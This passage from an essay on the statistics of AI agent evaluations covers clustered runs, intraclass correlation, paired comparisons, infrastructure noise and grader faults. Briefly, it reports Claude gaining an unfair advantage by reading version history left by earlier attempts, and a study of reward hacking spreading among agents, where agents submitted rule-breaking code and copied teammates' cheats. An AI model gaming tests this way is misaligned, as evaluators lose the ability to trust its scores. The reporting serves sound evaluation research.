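For most stages, Nguyen and colleagues report the average score across fields. They score the final verdict once per paper. An average is a reasonable summary of performance, but its uncertainty depends on what counts as one observation. Some of their charts show 95% confidence intervals for the stage averages without stating whether the sample size is the number of papers or the number of fields. For the planning stage, it could be 39 papers or 1,170 fields. With an ICC of 0.3 within papers, an interval that treated the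 1,170 fields as independent would be only about a third as wide as it should be.

For the verdicts, the unit is clearly the paper, but the evidence that GPT-5 did better than o3, the runner-up, is weak. GPT-5 agreed with the human researchers on 30 of the 39 papers and o3 on 26. A paired test would give its lowest possible p-value, 0.125, if GPT-5 agreed with the researchers on all 26 papers where o3 did, plus four more.

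### Grading the same transcript again

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which may score the same transcript differently each time. Averaging several scores per transcript reduces this noise but not the variation between runs, because the agent has still made only one attempt.

Suppose an agent's true quality varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the grader adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. With r runs, each graded g times, the variance of the average score is

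10²/r + 5²/(r × g)

One run graded once gives a standard error of 11.2 points. Grading that run 20 times lowers it only to 10.1, while grading 20 runs once each lowers it to 2.5. The ICC for gradings of the same run is 100/125 = 0.8, so a run is never worth more than 1.25 observations, however many times it is graded. A team that calculated its standard error from the spread of the 20 gradings would get 1.1 points, about a ninth of the true figure.

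Regrading is the right experiment when the question is about the grader. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge and then had GPT-5 grade the same work. On the interpretation stage, o3's score fell from 94.5 to 72.1 and GPT-5's from 91.3 to 77.4, which moved o3 from first to third among the four models. Repeating the GPT-4o gradings would not have revealed this, because averaging removes a judge's random errors but not its consistent preferences. On a sample of 128 checkpoints, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.66 and GPT-5's at 0.53, while the two judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.40.

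### Runs that inherit something

Separate runs can also depend on one another if they don't each start from a clean environment. Anthropic warns about leftover files and cached data, and describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts at a task. If the first of ten runs caches a faulty copy of a web page and the next nine reuse it, all ten may fail for the same reason.

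The effect of shared state depends on which runs inherit it. If runs of A inherit state only from other runs of A, they form a cluster, and counting them as independent observations overstates the precision. If B starts in a workspace that A has already used, B's score partly reflects A's work. This biases the comparison, and adjusting the sample size cannot correct the bias. The usual precaution is to give every run a clean copy of the environment, with its own cache.

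Some agents are designed to save lessons from one session to the next, including the robot-controlling agents that *SEAR* (2026) tests. In one series of sessions, an agent using Claude Opus wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on sixteen attempts, and in the only three failures the object had not moved. The checker later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent stopped trying whenever the checker reported success, and it had saved the checker's verdict in memory as a fact, so the mistake carried over to every later session.

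That series scored 4.6%, while two others with an identical setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Treating 700 attempts in the first series as independent would give a standard error of 0.8 points, which would seem to rule out both of the other results. When memory is part of the product, the experimental unit is a whole series that starts from an empty memory. *SEAR* has three such series for this setup, and the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from below zero to 38%.

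Agent sessions in the same code repository can also resemble each other, though less strongly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153 for three measures of behaviour across coding-agent sessions in the same repository. By the 1/ICC rule, even thousands of sessions from one repository would be worth only about 6 to 12 independent observations. The resemblance may come from the code itself as well as from anything earlier sessions left behind.

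### Agents that influence one another

Dependence between observations is strongest when agents read each other's work in progress. If a team of agents receives a new prompt or a new way of sharing messages, the team is the experimental unit. Its members don't count as separate replicates, because replicates must not influence one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads between agents, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so only code that broke the stated rules could pass every test. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

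Vaid's analysis counts each agent session once per round, so an experiment with 408 agents over three rounds contributes 1,224 observations. The main test compares cheating rates between conditions within each programming problem, then combines the results. A further analysis pools the experiments and allows for differences between problems and between experiments. Neither accounts for the team or network an agent belonged to.

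Counting each agent as an observation is reasonable for most of the experiments. Vaid wrote the shared record in advance, and each agent read it while working in a private copy of the task. The agents had no contact with one another, so each was a separate replicate, although those given the same problem still form a cluster. One of these experiments added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, with 168 agents in each condition. Another experiment put a reviewer and a worker in each of 180 small networks, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw the cheat copied it, though the reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case. Because each network had only one worker, counting workers is almost the same as counting networks.

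In the large-network experiment, by contrast, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and let the others see their neighbours' code from the previous round. That left 191 ordinary agents per network, or 2,292 in all. Counted over four rounds, they make up 9,167 of the study's 20,111 agents. But they came from only 12 networks, and even if the ICC within a network were as low as 0.1, they would be worth no more than 120 independent observations.

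Vaid's results show how strongly these agents depended on one another. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Four networks produce that many sessions over four rounds, so the 3,055 results amount to four networks in which cheating never started, all working on the same problem.

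The cheating rate was 12% in networks where honest agents gave warnings and 30% in networks without warnings. Each group had 764 agents in four networks. A test that treats the agents as independent would give a p-value far below one in a billion. A test that shuffles whole networks between the two groups can't give a p-value below 2/70, or about 0.03, even if every network with warnings had less cheating than every network without them. The warnings may well have worked, especially as they also reduced cheating in the experiments with separate agents. But adding more agents to the same eight networks would not lower that minimum, while adding two networks to each group would lower it to about 0.002.

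## What do repeated runs of the same tasks show?

Developers can also collect more scores by rerunning an agent on the same tasks. Ten clean runs of a task show how reliably the agent solves that task, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on a different one, so the two estimates need separate standard errors.

### Three standard errors for one score

Suppose a configuration runs each of 50 tasks ten times and passes half of the runs. A single score then has a variance of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. If the ICC for runs of the same task is 0.6, differences in task difficulty account for 0.15 of that variance, and variation between runs of the same task accounts for the remaining 0.10.

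If the team repeated all 500 runs on the same tasks, the difficulties would stay as they are. Only the run-to-run variation could move the average, and it averages out over 500 runs:

√(0.10/500) = 1.4 percentage points

If the team drew 50 new tasks instead, the difficulties would change too, and there are only 50 of them to average over:

√(0.15/50 + 0.10/500) = 5.7 points

The usual formula pools the scores and treats all 500 as independent:

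√(0.25/500) = 2.2 points

The pooled formula answers neither question, because it divides the variance between tasks by 500. For the same tasks, that variance should not be in the formula at all. For new tasks, the divisor should be 50. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for different numbers of runs:

| Runs per task | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
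| Pooled formula | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| New tasks | 7.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

With one run per task, the pooled formula is right for new tasks. It becomes inaccurate when the team adds more runs per task, because its result keeps shrinking while the true figure levels off near 5.5 points.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, has the data for all three calculations. Its baseline agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times in each of two separate sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in the other. Over all eight attempts per task, it never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and sometimes solved the other 35. The study puts the standard error for one session on the same tasks at 1.0 percentage points. The pooled formula would give about 1.8, and the standard error for new tasks is about 3.0.

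The pooled intervals mentioned in the first section, which were wrong by a factor of about two in each direction, come from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The models wrote each program in a single answer, without acting as agents. The median ICC was 0.744. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the models and allowed for the choice of problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level.

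Measuring only the variation between runs of the same tasks is sometimes appropriate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation "prediction noise" and variation from the choice of questions "data noise". Wang argues that prediction noise is enough only when the goal is to answer those particular questions, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Wang therefore objects to the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they cover only variation between runs. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, computes a similar interval from five sweeps but clearly labels it as variability on a fixed set of tasks.

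### Two formulas in one paper

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, urge evaluators to run agents repeatedly and report confidence intervals. For n tasks with T runs each and an average score of μ, their equation 3 gives the standard error as

√[μ(1 − μ)/(Tn)]

This is the pooled formula. Their equation 9, a page later, splits the variance into a part between tasks (σ_b²) and a part within them (σ_w²):

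variance of the average = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

For the configuration above, equation 3 gives 2.2 points and equation 9 gives 5.7. Between the two equations, the paper warns that pooling individual trial scores would violate the assumption of independence. A reader who uses equation 3 would get intervals much too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

The paper's own results don't have this fault. On the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, GPT-4o with web search answered 53 questions 64 times each and scored 22.7%. The published 95% interval is ±8.7 points, close to what equation 9 implies, whereas equation 3 would give ±1.4 points.

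Mustahsan and colleagues also measured ICCs, which other teams can use to estimate how much their own repeated runs are worth. They used all three levels of GAIA and a random sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. These are the results for the two models with web search that they ran on both benchmarks in full, with 64 runs per question:

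| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | 0.735 | 0.496 |

At these values, ten runs of a GAIA question give as much information about other questions as 1.3 to 2.7 independent runs. More recently, *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran a frontier model, Astra Max, five times on each of 29 scientific prediction tasks. The standard deviation was 0.150 within tasks and 0.219 between task averages, which gives a similar ICC of about 0.66. Four of the tasks accounted for 71% of the variation within tasks, and the model was fairly steady on the rest.

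An uncorrected ICC from only a few runs tends to be too high. The average of two runs is noisy, so task averages differ even when the tasks are equally hard. With T runs per task, the variance of the task averages is σ_b² + σ_w²/T, and the researcher has to subtract σ_w²/T to get the true variance between tasks. Zhou and colleagues make this correction. Mustahsan and colleagues do not, and their estimate for GPT-4o on GAIA Level 3 falls from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64, where the bias is negligible. This is roughly the pattern that the missing correction would produce.

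A high ICC also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o on GAIA Level 3 because its ICC was twice as high. But their figures imply that its run-to-run variance was also about twice as high, 0.094 against 0.044. GPT-4o scored only 6.6%, so it failed nearly every time. The ICC compares run-to-run variation with variation between questions, and GPT-4o's was low because its results hardly varied between questions. To judge how consistent an agent is, it is better to look directly at the variance within tasks.

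### Comparing two configurations on the same tasks

Comparing two configurations needs a different calculation because both attempt the same tasks. A task that is equally hard for both lowers both averages by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The difference still depends on the *task-by-configuration interaction*, which is how much one configuration's advantage over the other varies between tasks. For example, an instruction to write a failing test first might help with bugs that are easy to reproduce but waste time when the test is harder to write than the fix.

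The variance of a score now has three parts:

- D, the variance in difficulty that both configurations share
- I, the interaction variance, meaning how much each configuration's own strengths and weaknesses vary from task to task
- R, the variance between runs of the same task

With n tasks and T runs of each task by each configuration, the difference between the two averages has the variance

true variance = 2I/n + 2R/(nT)

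D has cancelled. The interaction has not, and only more tasks can average it out. A pooled, unpaired test ignores which task each score came from, so it uses

assumed variance = 2(D + I + R)/(nT)

This contains two mistakes that work in opposite directions. Including D makes the test too strict, while dividing I by nT instead of n makes it too lax. The test is too lax overall when the true variance is larger than the assumed one. Multiplying both by nT/2 gives

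T × I + R > D + I + R

which simplifies to

(T − 1) × I > D

Suppose D is 0.12, I is 0.03 and R is 0.10. These add up to the same 0.25 as before, and the ICC for each configuration is still 0.6. D is four times I, so the two mistakes cancel exactly at five runs per task. If the two configurations are equally good on average across all tasks of this kind, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has these actual rates:

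| Runs per task | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5% | 12% | 24% | 44% |

The condition doesn't depend on the number of tasks, n, because n divides both variances equally. At ten runs per task, the pooled test has a false-positive rate of 12% whether the benchmark has 50 tasks or 5,000.

In the example from the first section, configuration A beat B by 8 points over ten runs of 50 tasks, and the pooled test gave a p-value of about 0.01. For the claim that A is better on these 50 tasks, the variances above give a standard error of 2.0 points and a p-value below 0.0001. For the claim that A is better on tasks like them, the standard error is 4.0 points and the p-value is about 0.05. The pooled test therefore understates the evidence for the first claim and overstates it for the second. Running both configurations on the same tasks still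 halves the standard error for the second claim, which would have been 8.0 points if A and B had each attempted a separate set of 50.

A team can't detect the problem by checking its test on B and an exact copy of B. The two copies have the same strengths and weaknesses, so there is no interaction between them. The pooled test would give a false positive in only about 0.2% of such comparisons, however many runs the team made, and the team would wrongly conclude that the test was cautious.

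### How large is the interaction?

Whether the condition (T − 1) × I > D holds depends on the size of the interaction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) includes the interaction in a formula for planning comparisons between language models, where ω² is the interaction variance of both models together (0.06 in the example). Miller also warned against computing a pooled standard error from repeated answers to the same questions, but did not report measurements of ω² for real pairs of models.

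Wang later measured the variance of the difference between two models for a large collection of model pairs. With one run per question, it was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. At 50% this is 0.25, and the example gives nearly the same figure, 2 × (0.03 + 0.10) = 0.26. The unpaired test assumes 0.50, about twice as much.

Most of that variance came from runs rather than interaction. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from run-to-run variation. When Wang compared two coding models on SWE-bench Verified that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model), the ratio was about one sixth, so the interaction variance was about 1/36 of the run-to-run variance. If R stays at 0.10 and the total at 0.25, I is about 0.003, and the pooled test becomes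 too lax only beyond 54 runs per task.

Changing the scaffold may affect tasks more unevenly than changing the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses nearly 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It estimates an 84% probability that task-specific variation is larger between scaffolds than between models. A new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing the average much. This estimate is far from conclusive, but it is a reason to be more careful about pooling when comparing scaffolds.

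Pooling may therefore reduce power when a team rewords one sentence of a prompt, and produce too many false positives when it replaces its scaffold. In either case, the team doesn't have to guess the size of the interaction, because the differences on individual tasks already include it. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages three runs per configuration on each task, then computes standard errors from the differences on 93 or 100 tasks. This method works for any mixture of D, I and R, but benchmarks with few tasks or rare failures need other tests as well.

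### The same dispute about mice

Biologists have argued over the same design. Lazic and colleagues counted each randomly assigned period on or off a drug as a separate experimental unit, so four periods from one mouse gave a sample size of four.

Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, replied that this is right only if the experiment is about that particular mouse, because "whether a study is pseudoreplicated depends on its scope". A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about mice in general has to account for the similarity between measurements from the same animal.

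Jordan's simulations showed that when each mouse receives treatment A in one eye and treatment B in the other, an unpaired test can have far less power than a paired test if mice differ a lot from one another. This matches the agent comparison with one run per task, where the false-positive rate was 0.7% instead of 5%. Jordan also warned that when each mouse receives both treatments more than once, ignoring the resemblance between measurements from the same mouse can produce too many false positives. This matches the comparison with many runs per task.

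The variance calculation shows that Jordan's warning about extra false positives applies only when mice differ enough in how they respond to the treatments. Jordan attributes the false positives to everything that measurements from one mouse have in common, such as genes, age and environment, but anything that affects a mouse equally under both treatments cancels out of the comparison. With two periods per treatment, the pooled test is too lax only if the variance from differences in response (the interaction variance) is larger than the variance that the treatments share. With 20 periods per treatment, the test is too lax once the interaction variance exceeds a nineteenth of the shared variance.

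Lazic and colleagues describe a researcher who shows one monkey 100 pictures of happy or sad monkeys and records the activity of one neuron. They accept 100 as the sample size for a claim about that neuron in that monkey, but say the result reveals little about other monkeys. Adding a second monkey would bring the total to 200 trials but only two subjects. In an agent comparison, tasks correspond to the monkeys and repeated runs of each task correspond to the pictures.

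### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation between sweeps on a much larger scale than most teams can run, with 120 sweeps totaling 60,000 runs. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in training. They tested each combination at temperature 0 and at a higher temperature, usually the one the model's developers recommended.

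The gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between best and worst sweeps, mentioned in the first section, correspond to standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.5 points at the higher temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 increased the standard deviation for four combinations of model and scaffold and left it unchanged for two. A standard deviation estimated from ten sweeps is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so some of the increases may be due to chance, but the results do not support the idea that one sweep is enough at temperature 0.

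Temperature can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 in the same scaffold solved about 64% at both. A team that tests its agent at temperature 0 to reduce noise may therefore misjudge how well it will perform at the temperature they plan to use.

Miller gives another reason not to lower the temperature for this purpose. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance between answers but raises the variance between questions to 1/4. Repeated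 runs can average out only the variance between answers, so lowering the temperature to 0 triples the smallest variance that repetition can achieve.

Repeated sweeps show how reliably an agent solves each task, which a single sweep can't. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had an average score of 34.4% at its usual temperature. With five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, these figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. If the agent either always solved a task or never did, both would be 34.4%. The actual figures fall between these two cases, and the agent would be much more useful to someone who can check several attempts and keep the best one than to someone who needs it to succeed every time.

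The standard deviation of a few sweep percentages is an inefficient way to estimate how much scores vary between runs of the same tasks. Wang recommends calculating the variance between runs within each task, averaging it over all tasks, and dividing by the number of tasks to get the variance of a sweep's score. In a simulation of five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of success, the estimate from the five sweep percentages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. Both methods estimate the same quantity, and neither accounts for variation from the choice of questions.

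### Why the spread between sweeps leaves out the choice of tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran all 120 sweeps on the same 500 tasks. If the benchmark's creators had chosen easier tasks, all ten sweeps of a configuration would have scored higher, but the spread between them might have been about the same. The ten scores therefore contain no information about how much the average would change with a different set of tasks, and running a hundred sweeps wouldn't change that.

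Even with 500 tasks, the standard error can be much larger for new tasks than for the tasks tested. Devstral-2 in nano-agent averaged 63.5% at its usual temperature, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between sweeps. Averaging ten sweeps reduces the standard error to 0.35 points for these 500 tasks. For new tasks, it is about 1.9 points, and that assumes the 500 tasks are a random sample of the problems that interest the developer.

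Smaller benchmarks can give an even more misleading impression of stability. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026), one configuration solved 15 or 16 of 26 tasks in each of four sweeps. An interval based only on those four totals would extend about 0.8 tasks either side of the average. The study instead resampled the 26 tasks with replacement, keeping each task's four outcomes together, and obtained a 95% interval of 11 to 19.25 tasks.

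*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, ran one agent three times on each of 26 tasks and reports two intervals for the agent's average score. The 95% interval with the tasks fixed is 0.305 to 0.326, and the second interval is calculated by also resampling the tasks. According to the paper, neither interval predicts the result of a new sweep. An average of several sweeps varies less than a single sweep. In the example with 50 tasks, the standard deviation of one sweep was 4.5 points, while the standard error of the ten-sweep average on the same tasks was 1.4 points.

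The choice of tasks also affects how many sweeps a comparison needs. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of sweeps per configuration. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, when sweeps have a standard deviation of σ, it is

2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

With a median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine sweeps of each configuration, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These counts hold for claims about the benchmark's 500 tasks, because σ includes only the variation between runs.

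For a claim about new tasks, the calculation must also include the interaction. If I is 0.03, as in the example, nine sweeps give only about a 33% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement. Unlimited sweeps would raise that to no more than 45%, because the interaction alone contributes a standard error of 1.1 points. If the two configurations are as alike as Wang's two coding models, nine sweeps give about a 72% chance, close to the intended 80%. The formula is a reasonable guide for small changes to an agent, but it can greatly overstate the chance of detection for changes that help on some tasks and hurt on others.

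## Can an outage or a machine setting pass for a better prompt?

Runs can also fail together because of something outside both the task and the agent. All the runs in an experiment may share a model provider, a rate-limited account, a network and a grading program. If one of these breaks down, dozens of runs can fail at once, and a test that counts runs treats each failure as separate evidence against whichever configuration was running.

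Suppose A and B are equally good, and each would pass 250 of its 500 runs. While B is running, a provider outage causes 80 of its runs to fail, 40 of which would have passed. The final scores are 50% for A and 42% for B. The usual test on 500 runs a side gives a p-value of about 0.01, even though one event caused the whole difference. If an outage like this hit one session in five, the test would give a significant result for two identical configurations about 27% of the time, instead of 5%.

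Averaging the runs of each task first doesn't solve this problem. If B ran through the benchmark one sweep at a time, the outage would have spoiled one or two of its ten runs on every task. A would then be slightly ahead on most tasks. With the variances from the previous section's example, a paired test on the 50 task differences would give a p-value below 0.001, so the better analysis would make the false result look stronger.

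Researchers have found such failures in their own data. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a first experiment that counted 30 episodes as failures when the connection to the model had dropped. In a later test, the simulator's vision service went offline. The agent correctly reported this, but the grader marked its response as a failure. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain run by language models, treated every failed call to a model as a decision to order nothing and logged it as a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 calls for one model and 8 for another, Luna. Luna's account allowed only 20 requests per minute, and its "violations" disappeared once the software stayed within that limit.

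### Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent

If A runs on Monday and B on Tuesday, the difference between their scores has three parts:

observed difference = (A − B) + (Monday − Tuesday) + random variation between runs

More runs reduce only the last part. No statistical test can separate the first two, because A never ran on Tuesday and B never ran on Monday. Suppose day-to-day conditions shift a configuration's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. If A and B are equally good and pass about half their runs, a test on 500 runs of each gives a false positive 14% of the time. With 5,000 runs of each, the rate is 51%.

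Comparisons often confound a configuration with the session or period in which it ran. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, one version of a coding agent solved 20 of 30 tasks and a revised version solved 16 of the same 30. The two ran in separate sessions, so the data can't show whether the revision or the session made the difference. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* compares some configurations that ran at least a day apart. The provider offered no fixed model version, so it could have changed the model in between, and pairing results by task can't remove the effect of a change that applies to a whole period. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) warns that scaffolds and editor extensions also update themselves, sometimes with new hidden instructions to the model, so scores can shift within days even if the developer changes nothing.

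The evidence on how much scores vary from day to day is mixed. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term trend, but attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms. The combined rhythms moved the average score by 14% of the scale from lowest to highest point. They suspect that providers save computing power when their servers are busy, which lowers answer quality somewhat, but did not test this.

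The evidence for a daily rhythm is indirect. The researchers found no peak at 24 hours and inferred the rhythm from peaks at 21 and 31 hours. But a daily cycle that changes over the week should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours. They also tested only one problem, and a benchmark's average score would swing as much only if scores on most of its tasks rose and fell together.

Other measurements suggest smaller effects. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests models on the same tasks every day, shows slight daily fluctuations for all models over two weeks. Two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, and no model showed a consistent trend. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), an agent using GPT-4.1 performed about equally well on each of five days, although it responded faster at the weekend. Crashed runs were most common on Monday (five) and Wednesday (four). The performance comparison covers only successful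 runs, so it would not show an outage that made runs fail completely.

### Six resource settings on one benchmark

Machine settings can also change scores. Agent benchmarks usually run each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores on Google's cloud service didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

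The cause was how strictly the system enforced memory limits. Container software uses two memory settings, the amount it guarantees a container and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended value, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used another company's system, which let containers temporarily exceed that value.

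Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended values (1x) to no limit at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. These are the results that it published:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | — |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear change from 1x (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above 1x (p < 0.01) |

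Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by almost two thirds (p < 0.001), but the score hardly moved. Most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution. Beyond 3x, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra resources were also helping the agent solve more tasks, for instance by letting it install large software packages or run memory-heavy test suites.

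Anthropic does not state how many runs it made at each setting or what it counted as one observation when calculating its p-values. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so 6 points equals about five tasks going from never solved to always solved. If the agent passed about half its runs, a test that pooled them would need about 920 runs per setting, or ten per task, to give a p-value of 0.01 for that difference. Such a test could still overstate the evidence that memory would help as much on other tasks, especially since Anthropic names two tasks that improved significantly with more memory. The steady fall in errors is convincing even without a test, because killing fewer containers directly reduces errors. The p-value of 0.40 is weaker evidence that there was no effect, since an experiment with too few runs could also miss a small effect.

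Anthropic saw a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. It ran 227 problems ten times each while varying the memory, and scores rose steadily with memory, reaching 1.54 points above the baseline at five times the memory. It gives no p-value. If each setting had 2,270 runs and the agent passed half of them, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points in a pooled test, so it could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers responded more slowly at busy times, but it has not measured this formally.

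Identical resource limits can still favor A or B. One Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A prompt that encourages installing the packages would look worse on a small machine and might look better on a large one.

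Time limits can have an even larger effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on an updated version of the benchmark. With GPT-5.4 as the model, Codex scored about 20 points higher under the standard time limits. When they allowed 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the extra time shrank the gap from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower. Slow responses from the model provider could therefore lower its score much more than Codex's, even if both ran side by side.

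A developer can also overlook settings that seem to have nothing to do with performance. Microsoft tested whether agents would choose its Azure cloud service when the prompt named no provider, and they did. But the test ran under a user account called "azureuser", so the word "azure" appeared in every file path the agent saw. Repeating the test under the same account would not have shown whether the name influenced the choice. In another test, several models given the same request chose Microsoft's .NET software on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux.

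### How Terminal-Bench changed its limits

Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 29% of those, the problem was the environment, including resource limits that were too tight even for the reference solution. For version 2.1, they raised such limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its grader needed. They otherwise kept the limits close to the values the tasks' creators had chosen, because resources are part of what makes a task difficult.

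For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers went further and followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the tasks should need, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed its maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

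A long time limit reduces noise, but the benchmark then no longer penalises slow agents. A developer whose users will wait only ten minutes should test with a ten-minute limit and count timeouts as failures.

The maintainers also adopted version numbers that show which results are still comparable. The first number changes when agents must be rerun, for example because the time limit changed or the maintainers removed tasks that every recent model solves. The second changes when only the grading must be redone. A change in the third leaves old scores valid.

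### Runs that nobody graded

A fault in the grader can affect far more runs than an outage can. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on many benchmarks. One of these is TAU-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL had tested nine models in two scaffolds, one built for this benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one for general use (Generalist). On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing data, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling.

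TAU-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. A conversation ends when the agent takes a closing action, such as transferring the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often finished its work, sent a last message and quit. The customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader didn't run and the system stored a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's.

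Liu replayed the recorded actions through the benchmark's grader without rerunning any agent. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, Tool-Calling's barely changed, and the 13-point gap became a tie. Much of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, which the benchmark passes as long as the agent leaves the data unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the data, Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 previously ungraded conversations that passed on those tasks, the agent had made the required change.

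No significance test could have revealed this error. The gap was calculated from 531 Generalist conversations, and if Tool-Calling had a similar number, a pooled test would have given a p-value below 0.0001. More runs would have lowered the p-value further.

Liu also found errors in how benchmarks record and regrade runs:

- HAL counted some model calls twice when calculating costs. The reported cost was exactly double the true one in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so comparisons of cost between agents were unreliable.
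- In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions also contained actions by the grader, which had replayed the correct solution in the same environment.
- On a related benchmark, τ²-bench, the regrading software failed to recognise the type of agent in four files and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software printed warnings about individual steps but still produced a score.

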